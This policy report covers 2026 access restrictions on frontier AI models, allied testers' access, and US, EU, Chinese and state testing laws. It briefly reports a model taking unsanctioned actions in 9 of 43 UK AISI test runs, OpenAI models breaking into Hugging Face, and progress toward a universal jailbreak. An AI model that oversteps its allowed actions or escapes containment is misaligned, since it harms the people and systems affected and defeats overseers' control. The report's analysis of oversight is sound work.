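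Favoritism can also arise without bad intent. Officials who must approve 20 companies in a few days will tend to pick ones they know, which are usually large firms with offices in Washington. They may never consider a small company that maintains important software. Outsiders would struggle to notice the omission because the government has not published its lists. When Lutnick reopened Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions in June, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that it was unclear which companies would be among them.

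Developers would not be neutral either if they chose the early users. CNBC noted that Anthropic and OpenAI often included major business customers in their early-access groups. A developer has a commercial reason to favor clients who spend heavily and to leave out a security firm that competes with its own products. It is also not accountable to voters. But the case for public rules is stronger when officials choose, because a customer they reject could lose early access to every covered model, while a customer rejected by one developer can try another.

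Published criteria would reduce both kinds of favoritism. They could include whether an organization runs critical infrastructure or maintains software that many others depend on, whether it can keep the model secure, and whether it has the staff to fix the flaws it finds. An applicant could then see why it qualified or not. Mingyan Liu has proposed that NIST set criteria based on what an organization does, which would be a suitable starting point. Anthropic's verification programs show that a developer can take applications instead of only issuing invitations, although the company still makes the final decision.

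If more organizations met the criteria than a developer could serve, officials would still have to choose among them, and favoritism could return. A published order of priority would help, such as one that puts maintainers of widely used software ahead of companies that want the model only for their own networks. A lottery among equally qualified applicants would be cruder but very hard to manipulate.

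The main argument against publishing the names of organizations with access to a powerful hacking model is that attackers would learn whose accounts to steal. That argument doesn't apply to the selection criteria, or to figures on how many organizations in each sector applied and how many got access. Officials could give the names to congressional committees in confidence and publish them once the model is generally available.

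A rejected applicant also needs some way to object. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure whenever the government restricts a model, provide access to the courts, and possibly give itself the power to overturn the decision. The proposal is meant for developers, but the same protections could cover organizations that want to be users. Court review would be too slow for a preview that lasts 13 days, so written reasons and a quick review by a second official would be more useful. For a model like Mythos 5.1, which stays restricted for months, a judge would have time to rule while the decision still mattered.

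## Allied governments' access to American models

Allied governments want American frontier models for testing and for cyber defense. Testing bodies such as UK AISI need unreleased models, often with reduced safeguards, to measure the models' abilities and warn developers about weaknesses. Cyber-defense agencies need working models to find and repair flaws in their own countries' systems. In 2026 the US government interrupted both kinds of access and later relented on both.

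### Britain's arrangements with developers

UK AISI gets models because developers agree to provide them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to demand them, and that only new legislation could give it one. For almost three years, developers' goodwill was enough to secure access. By September 2025, Anthropic was giving government researchers its systems at several stages of development, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Testers could then report weaknesses while the company still had time to fix them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests.

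The institute also worked with its American counterpart to test an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and to assess China's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar bodies, often with British help.

On April 16, nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic said British financial institutions would get it within a week, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). Later that month, the White House objected to a wider expansion of access.

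The June export order cut UK AISI off in the middle of an evaluation. By late July, the institute was testing Mythos 5 again, with Anthropic's cyber classifiers switched off. Anthropic was still negotiating access to the restricted model for other foreign organizations at that time.

### The EU's long wait for Mythos

Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several EU member states demanded access to Mythos Preview in the spring. The Next Web reports that they had learned the model had found flaws in systems that European banks, governments and infrastructure operators use every day, and that no European institution could see the findings.

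Anthropic met the European Commission in San Francisco on May 29 and then invited it to arrange access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*, the EU first had to set up a mechanism with suitable security safeguards. ENISA was among the roughly 150 organizations Anthropic added to Project Glasswing on June 2, CPO Magazine reports. NATO also joined the program, according to Techzine.

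The export order of June 12 arrived before ENISA had used the model. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud* describes a meeting the agency had already arranged with Anthropic for that month, but ENISA then learned that it would no longer get access. Anthropic may have been more cautious than the order required. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter named Fable 5 and Mythos 5, while ENISA's invitation was for the older Mythos Preview, which some existing users kept. The Next Web noted that the order did not appear to settle which Glasswing members could keep the preview, so Anthropic was in effect deciding case by case. Anthropic had just been threatened with criminal penalties, which gave it good reason not to add a new foreign agency.

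The Commission then approached the White House, and the two had held talks by June 25, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The leaders of the G7, a group of large democracies, had met in Evian, France, within days of the order, and Chatham House reported that the G7 countries discussed a scheme for trusted partners. When Mythos 5 came back in late June, it went to American organizations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure", in Anthropic's words, quoted by DW. ENISA, which helps defend such infrastructure in Europe, still did not qualify.

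Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30. The next day the Commission confirmed that the invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access" and promised to intensify its talks with Anthropic, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). On September 10 Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier announced that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

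That was 104 days after the San Francisco meeting. The export controls had been in force for only 18 of those days, so they explain a small part of the wait. Techzine writes that the two sides negotiated for months over the nature and scope of the access, which covers defensive use only. Anthropic's continued coordination with the US government over foreign partners probably explains some of the other 86 days.

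OpenAI moved faster. Regnier said ENISA already had the company's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, which had launched a week earlier. American policy evidently did not stop OpenAI from supplying a European agency with a very capable model. But ENISA was still a version behind on models from Anthropic, which had released Mythos 5.1 nine days before Regnier's announcement.

### Mythos 5.1 and the request to wait

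Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI before releasing it to selected American organizations on September 1, as the Financial Times first reported. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, writes that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. American organizations comparable to the institute did get access. British officials feared that American developers were turning protectionist, and Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes a fear that only Washington would get to review frontier AI.

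Anthropic gave no reason for not submitting Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The British government avoided criticizing the company, and the Cabinet Office said that UK AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic" (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). A spokesperson also pointed out that the institute had just tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on September 3.

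A likely explanation emerged on September 24, when Politico reported that ONCD had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior administration official told Politico that the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners got the models. The official added, "Because they're American companies and this has been our policy".

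The official said the policy applied to every new frontier model, but the testing of Mythos Preview is hard to reconcile with that. UK AISI published its tests of the model in April, when CISA, the agency that helps defend American infrastructure, still had no access. The British tests of GPT-6 Astra are easier to reconcile with the policy, because American agencies may have finished their review before those tests began. Nobody has published the dates when each government received that model.

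The date of ONCD's request is also unclear. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) and Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) both report that the request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. If so, officials must have made the request by September 1, more than three weeks before Politico's report. This is plausible because Anthropic said at the launch that it was coordinating foreign access with the government.

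*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) instead connects the request with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on September 22. By the time of Politico's report, UK AISI could have tested those models as an ordinary customer. But it stood to lose the chance to warn the developers before launch, and perhaps access to versions with weaker safeguards.

The dispute coincided with a wider disagreement at the United Nations in New York, where President Trump met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, on September 22. Butcher reports that Burnham pledged there to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek common international safety standards. Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves, and he presided over the signing of a self-regulation agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Kommersant,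 he also said that "globalist" organizations should not interfere in the development of American models. Asking a foreign tester to wait is consistent with that view, although officials justified the request on security grounds.

### The October reversal

On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) says developers could again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the White House. Butcher adds that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied privately for the change, and that it covered Google DeepMind as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. The White House did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about it.

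Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. That is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so the restriction probably lasted longer. For Mythos 5.1, 40 days had passed since the launch.

The reversal removed an American objection but did not oblige any developer to share a model. In September neither Anthropic nor the British government would say whether UK AISI would receive Mythos 5.1 later, eWeek reported. But the two kept working together, and on October 23 they published parallel reports on UK AISI's July tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 test runs.

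Britain regained its access, apparently without dropping its support for regulation. Narayan planned to argue in a speech on October 12 that frontier developers could not be left to regulate themselves. He was also due to announce stricter rules on how operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related security breaches. The American position was also shifting a little. On October 9, Trump's AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models.

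### The American case for going first

The American security argument applies the idea of a head start for defenders to whole countries. If American agencies get a model a few weeks before anyone else, they can fix flaws in the most important domestic systems while few others can look for them. This is a reasonable argument for making a large group of foreign banks and telecommunications companies wait for access.

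The concern about theft is much less convincing for UK AISI, a single government body whose job is to report what it finds, in a country that already shares intelligence with the United States. Butcher reports that the institute's former chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told the Guardian that the developers themselves "do not have security that would prevent an adversarial country from stealing the models". If he is right, giving one more careful tester access adds little to the risk of theft.

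Testers can make mistakes, as UK AISI's July tests showed, and the resulting accidents can easily cross borders. American officials could raise this risk in reply, but an American tester could have the same kind of accident. A shared rule on how to contain a model during tests would deal with the problem better than a rule about who tests first.

The official's other reason was that the companies are American. That explains why Washington has influence over them, but not what anyone gains from the delay. The description also fits Google DeepMind awkwardly, since it has an American owner but is based in London.

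The United States increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, in the view of Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy institute, given in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. A British-led network of testing institutes that depends on early access to American models can therefore look to Washington like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad, he argues. The lawyer Preston Byrne suggests that Britain would get software earlier if it regulated online speech less heavily.

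UK AISI's tests give Britain little direct control over American companies, but publishing a bad result could embarrass a developer or strengthen the case for regulation. An administration that opposes international standards might dislike that influence even if it had no security concerns.

### The allied case for early access

Allies argue that the United States cannot fully secure its own systems while theirs stay exposed. Banks in Frankfurt and Chicago use many of the same operating systems and browsers, and an attacker who breaks into a European supplier may be able to reach its American customers. Jones reports that Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, called the first Mythos model "serious enough to warrant the attention of all the finance ministers".

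But shared software also supports the American case for restricting access. If an American company uses Mythos to find a flaw in a browser and the browser's maker fixes it, European users get the fix too. They need prompt warnings and people to install the patch, but not the model. Allies have a stronger claim to the model for software that only they use, such as a national tax system, because no American organization is likely to examine it for them.

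Some good evidence suggests that second testers catch what the first ones miss. UK AISI quickly made progress toward a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, which a much longer bug bounty program had failed to find. The Next Web reports that Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the exclusion over Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said that UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right about capacity, a rule that makes Britain wait delays the larger of the two testing bodies.

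Two testers are most useful when they work differently. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, already use Inspect, UK AISI's open-source software for running evaluations. A fault in Inspect could affect all of their results. A second test still adds information, because teams that share software can choose different tasks and interpret the results differently.

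Testing in sequence also leaves less time for whoever tests second. Suppose a developer has a model ready 30 days before launch and American agencies take the first 20. UK AISI then has 10 days, which is enough for its automated tests but not for full red-teaming. If the American agencies use all 30 days, British testers get no time unless the developer postpones the launch.

Allies also warn that unreliable access will push them to build their own models or buy from other countries. This threat is fairly weak in the near term, because China's open models still trailed the best American ones in July and a new national developer would need years and a lot of money to catch up. But the British government plans to use frontier AI to defend its own departments against cyberattacks. Because the leading developers are American, a sudden cutoff could weaken those defenses as well as delay a test.

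McBride thinks any British AI strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". Cavanaugh and Camilleri are more optimistic about the institute but want it to depend less on early access. They suggest it help build a domestic industry of firms able to evaluate AI for critical infrastructure. Britain's national accreditation body could certify these firms. They also want more research on verification and on ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions. These measures would give Britain more expertise of its own but would not replace access to new American models before release.

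Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wants independent testing to be mandatory because he says an institute that depends on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth". A British law would give developers a legal reason to share a model even when the White House preferred a delay. But developers could respond by launching later in Britain, or not at all, so the law would work best if several large markets had the same requirement.

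### Arrangements that could serve both sides

The simplest compromise would be for developers to give American and British testers a model on the same day. The two governments have already tested models jointly, so they would not have to invent a method. American agencies could keep their classified tests to themselves while UK AISI examined, for example, the safeguards. To address the American concern about domestic systems, UK AISI could promise to report any serious flaw to the affected American agency immediately and publish nothing about it until a patch was available. Developers would have to support two teams at the same time, but they would get the results sooner.

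If the US government insisted on having access first, it could take a short, fixed head start. If American agencies had the first seven days to themselves, UK AISI would have 23 of the 30 days in the example above. Its access would have to begin automatically on the eighth day, because otherwise American officials could extend the delay whenever they were busy or at odds with the British government.

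Defenders need a different arrangement because they use a model for months. One option is a list like the one of approved American institutions in the Commerce Department's letter of June 26. It could include ENISA, national cyber agencies and companies that run power grids or payment systems in allied countries. ENISA's terms are a reasonable starting point. The EU had to set up security safeguards first, and the agency may use the model only for defense.

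However, Lutnick could change the June list at any time, which would make it hard for allies to plan. A better agreement would name the grounds for removing an organization and require notice except in an emergency. In return, allied users could agree to security inspections and to losing access if they let the model leak. American officials would give up some bargaining power, but allies would have less reason to look for another supplier.

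The US government could also tell allies about the software flaws that American models find without giving them access to the models. GOLD EAGLE, the American clearinghouse for such flaws, could send urgent findings to allied cyber agencies as soon as it had checked them. This would address the complaint that European governments made in the spring, and it would suit American officials who worry that the models could leak. Allied agencies would still need direct access to the models to check software that nobody in the United States uses.

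## Testing duties in statute and in proposed laws

No US federal statute requires anyone to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities before release. The European Union requires developers to test their most powerful models but lets them release the models without permission. China requires a security assessment and official clearance before a public launch. California and New York require large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, but let each developer choose which tests the plan contains. The main bill in Congress builds on California's law and adds outside auditors and an emergency power to stop a model.

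### Rules already on the books

| Law | Which models | Who tests | What the developer must show | Can the state stop a release? | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | The developer; the European Commission can also evaluate | That it has assessed and reduced the risks | No approval step, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
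| China's 2023 generative AI rules | Public services that could influence opinion | The developer or a hired assessor, then regulators | That the service meets security and content standards | Yes | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |
| California's SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | The developer, under its own plan | That it has published the plan and follows it | No | $1 million per violation |
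| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California | The developer, under its own plan | Much the same as California | No | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires a developer to evaluate a model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). The developer must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Under a separate article, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached, or will reach, the computing threshold, so the notice can be due before training ends.

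A developer never has to wait for the Commission's answer. If the developer's documents are not enough, the Commission can examine the model or appoint experts to do so, and it can then order the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. The power to examine models exists to check compliance and investigate risks, so it would not have helped ENISA get Mythos, which the agency wanted for defensive work.

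The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Act delayed the Commission's power to enforce them until August 2, 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The 2026 amendments to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, mainly postponed its rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. They kept the duty to test models with systemic risk.

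China's rules are the closest to licensing. Before launching a covered service, a company must assess it or hire someone to do so, and submit the results to the provincial internet regulator. Officials run their own tests, and the national regulator decides whether to accept the filing. The technical standard for these assessments lists 31 kinds of risk, most of them about content, such as political subversion, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. A model that avoids forbidden subjects could therefore pass without anyone having measured how well it can attack a computer network.

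The rules also cover only services offered to the public in China. They do not cover a developer's internal use of a model, or foreigners who download its weights. Beijing would need powers other than the filing system, and a different justification, to limit foreign access to its best models. *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026) described both the United States and China in July as tightening control over frontier models, with governments seeking a say in who may use them and which capabilities stay restricted.

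California's SB 53, already in force, relies on disclosure instead of what Anthropic, which endorsed it, called "prescriptive technical mandates". A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. For each new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarizes the assessments it made under that framework. The developer must also report any critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. It breaks the law if it skips tests it promised to run, but not if the tests it promised were weak.

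The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought most of the text into line with California's law. The amended act keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's, and sets up an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

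Suppose a developer discovers a week before launch that its new model can break into bank networks and that the model's safeguards often fail. In California, the developer could still launch if its framework allowed this and it described the assessment honestly. In the EU, it would have to reduce the risk first or face a fine, and the Commission could order a recall. In China, the regulator could block the launch but might not have tested for this skill, so China's law is not necessarily the most likely to stop this model, even though it gives the strongest power to stop a release.

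Other states are following California. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that SB 53, the RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts share core priorities with international approaches. It describes an emerging consensus on publishing and implementing safety frameworks. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. The Massachusetts proposal is part of a larger economic development bill. Anthropic and safety groups support the proposal, while OpenAI and Google oppose it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

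### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Developers would publish their safety frameworks, and licensed auditors called independent verification organizations would judge whether the safeguards were adequate, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The draft did not require government approval before a model's release. It would also give CAISI, which now has no statute of its own, a formal legal basis in the Commerce Department, according to a summary by Rep. Obernolte's office.

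The draft would have overridden, or "preempted", some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Preemption is the main thing AI companies stand to gain from a federal bill. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced only the draft's section on frontier models, on July 23, as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes the bill as a stand-alone measure drawn from the larger proposal. The bill shortens the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, as *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes. It omits the draft's protections for whistleblowers, which are listed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act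 of 2026* (2026). Its preemption clause, unlike the draft's, does not expire after three years.

The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and sorts their developers into three tiers. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the duties, which accumulate:

- Every frontier developer must publish a report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, and must report critical safety incidents.
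- A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish and follow a safety framework. A third party audits its compliance every year.
- A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also retain a licensed verification organization to judge whether its safeguards are good enough.

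The annual audit resembles California's approach because the auditor checks whether the company did what it promised. But the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for those promises, so a developer could not comply by writing an empty framework. The verification organization would assess the safeguards themselves and would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no agreed way to calculate either, so much would depend on the methods each organization proposed in its license application.

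None of this guarantees an independent test before each launch. Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, a verification organization would have to report at least every six months. At Google's pace this fall, a developer could release a dozen or more models between reports. The organization would have continuous access to the developer's records and could report more often, but it could not delay a release. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

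The tiers leave some gaps. A laboratory that had spent billions on research but sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, because the higher tiers require revenue as well as spending. It would not have to adopt a framework, and it would have to publish risk assessments only if it made them under a framework it chose to adopt. Commerce could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so it could not add a dangerous model that took little computing power to train.

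If a developer gives a model to selected users under confidentiality rules for security reasons, it may send its report to Commerce and postpone publication. This provision suits the limited releases of 2026 well. Anthropic could have used it to launch Project Glasswing without telling attackers exactly what Mythos Preview could do. Supplying a model mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, so testers could have the model before the report was due.

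### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The thresholds for such a risk are 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage, as in California. The harm must come from a model that helps with a weapon, engages in certain criminal conduct on its own, or escapes control. The Secretary's order could cover internal use as well as release, and could apply to particular groups of users.

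The Secretary would start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary view of the risk. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent to wait. The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary would have to hand over the evidence and justify the order there. A decision would be due 30 days after the request. The provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only with new findings.

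Under this bill, a developer could not challenge a provisional order in court until a final order replaced it, except by arguing that the law was unconstitutional. Commerce's June order against Anthropic lasted 18 days. If Commerce had issued it under this bill, the order would have ended before a court could consider whether the evidence supported it. The Secretary would have to publish final orders and decisions to lift an order, but not provisional orders.

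Anthropic would still have been better protected than it was in June. Lutnick would have had to state what would end the order, give Congress a copy within three days and disclose his evidence at a hearing. He would also have needed to believe that Fable 5 threatened a catastrophe, not just that a foreign intelligence service might use it. That belief would have been hard to justify on the public evidence.

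Under the bill, Anthropic's best technical argument, that other public models could write the same exploit as Fable 5, might have carried less weight than the company expected. The bill excludes publicly accessible information only if people can get it "from a source other than a foundation model", so answers from a rival's chatbot would not qualify. Anthropic could instead have cited another part of the definition, which covers help with weapons only if that help "is not publicly available", and argued that help from a public model is available. The drafters seem to have wanted to stop developers from excusing one dangerous model by pointing to another, but the two clauses leave room for dispute.

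The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model, which might include the kind of request that delayed GPT-5.6. A developer could sue over an action that bypassed the procedure. But officials could avoid the requirement by giving another reason. Lutnick's June letter cited diversion to foreign military intelligence, and a future secretary could do the same under the existing export powers. Congress would have to specify how the new procedure applies when a national-security control has the same effect as a recall to close that gap.

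A developer that disobeyed an emergency order could face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to 10 years. The limit is $1 million a day for breaches of the reporting and verification duties.

The FRONTIER Act partly provides two safeguards that the Center for American Progress wants for such a power: disclosure and access to courts. It omits another, a way for Congress to overturn an order. The decision would remain with the Secretary of Commerce, who also issued the June order. The Secretary would have to consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security, but the Under Secretary could not block an order and would owe the job to the Secretary.

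### Anthropic's draft bill

Dario Amodei argued in June that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but he did not settle how hard it should be for the government to do so. On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that a company spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, which the company had promoted to lawmakers since June.

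The draft would allow the government to block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Those thresholds are close to the FRONTIER Act's. The main difference is in the procedure. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Commerce would have to petition a federal court and prove its case there, and that no other agency or official could suspend a model.

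The FRONTIER Act would let the government act first and leave the developer to seek relief, whereas Anthropic's draft would keep the model available until a judge agreed to stop it.

Independent evaluators would register with Commerce and periodically examine the developers and their models. The developer could pay them if the fee did not depend on the result. As in the FRONTIER Act, evaluators would have 72 hours to notify Commerce of an imminent risk. But Stanciuc reports that Shakeel Hashim of Transformer, an AI policy publication, objects that the draft has no licensing or standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Hashim considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act for this reason and because it makes blocking a model harder.

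Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. This is a serious weakness because the evaluator's customer is the company that wants to pass. Licensing would reduce the problem but not remove it. Under the FRONTIER Act, very large developers would still choose their own verifier, but a verifier that approved inadequate safeguards could lose its license. The Act would also make licensed verifiers immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe, which would weaken another incentive for careful work.

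Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry", partly because Anthropic had proposed it. Anthropic built its reputation on asking for tough rules, but critics thought its bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop than the leading bill in Congress would.

There is a reasonable case for requiring the government to go to court first. In June, under that rule, a judge would have made officials produce their evidence before Anthropic's models went offline. When a danger is urgent, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours. The rule would also protect any developer the government wanted to punish.

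The difficulty is the standard of proof. Officials may have good reason to worry about a model before they can show that a disaster is imminent, and by the time they can, the damage may have begun. Delay does the most harm with open weights, while a court-first rule is easier to defend for a hosted model, which the developer can switch off once a judge agrees. A compromise would let Commerce restrict a model for a few days on its own authority, with automatic review by a judge before the restriction could continue. That would be stricter on the government than the FRONTIER Act's 45 days, but the model would not stay online while lawyers prepared the case.

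The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights. This is in tension with Anthropic's support for SB 53 and the Massachusetts proposal, since it would replace rules of the same kind. Anthropic had long argued for a federal framework, as it repeated when explaining how it complies with SB 53. But replacing state rules with a weaker federal one would lower the overall standard. By October 20 the company had told lawmakers that it would rewrite the preemption wording, which it called "not precise enough". It announced no change to the test for blocking a model or to the rules for evaluators.

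The FRONTIER Act raises the same issue. Rep. Trahan's office says its preemption clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, though state attorneys general who opted in could help enforce the federal rules. If Commerce set low minimum requirements, states could not respond by tightening their own laws. But developers in every state would face the same duties, including outside verification, which California does not require.

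### Bills that go further, and where they stand

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would create a program in the Energy Department to evaluate models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A developer that had not met these duties could not deploy its model, and would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day if it did. A bad test result would not automatically block a model's release.

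The other bill that would require evaluation before deployment, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act (H.R. 6356), deals mainly with discrimination by automated decisions and would do little about a model that can hack. The AI Kill Switch Act, which had been introduced by August, is closer to the emergency power in the FRONTIER Act. The Center for American Progress groups the two as early attempts to address some of the issues raised by restrictions on frontier models.

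A narrower bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), has made more progress. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0. The bill would authorize CAISI by statute, which would make the position of government testers more secure, but it would not by itself require developers to submit models. In his *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, the committee's chairman supported amendments to raise CAISI's funding and said the center should perhaps get even more.

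The FRONTIER Act was introduced with six sponsors, three from each party. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists its referral to two House committees the same day and, as of September, no vote since. One sponsor, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee session in September to amend and vote on the bill. Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that he also wanted to add language on containment after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

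In October, Anthropic's text was still a proposal with no publicly named sponsor. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. Its supporters would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where the sponsors, committees and terms of a deal on state laws could be different.

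## What the restrictions have achieved and what they have cost

The main security reason for restricting a model is to let defenders repair software before attackers have an equally capable model. Whether a restriction achieves this depends on three lengths of time, all counted from the day it starts:

- d, how long the restriction lasts
- g, how long attackers must wait for an equal model from another source
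- p, how long defenders need to find flaws, write fixes and install them

Attackers can get the restricted model after d days or an equal one after g days, so the protection lasts for the shorter of the two. Defenders finish in time only if

p ≤ min(d, g)

The limited preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days, the June export-control order lasted 18 days, and a full review under Executive Order 14409 can last 30 days. Estimates of g, the time until a rival model arrives, run from about two to seven months, so all three restrictions end before then, and defenders would have had the full length of each. Each extra day of restriction adds a day of protection, but only until the restriction's length, d, reaches g.

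Defenders who run out of time still benefit from the fixes they have installed. If a bank needs 90 days to install all its fixes and works at a steady pace, it installs 14% of them in 13 days, 20% in 18 and a third in 30. It reduces its risk more if it fixes the most dangerous flaws first.

Defenders also need to have the model while attackers don't have it. The June order took Mythos 5 away from everyone, and approved American organizations got it back on the fourteenth day, so they had it for only four days of the order. Some of them still had the older Mythos Preview. In a 30-day review, only the government has the model, and a bank or hospital can't start using it until the partner stage.

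However, attackers do not always gain unrestricted use of a model when an order ends. Mythos 5 stayed limited to selected organizations after June 30, and Fable 5 returned with safeguards that an attacker would have had to break.

### How long attackers have to wait

For an attacker, the easiest equally capable model to get is usually an open-weight one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measured general ability on an index that combines many tests. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. But Moonshot had published the weights on November 4, 64 days after Fable 5.1 came out. The 64-day gap is the better estimate of g, because attackers could download Kimi K3.1 Pro from November 4.

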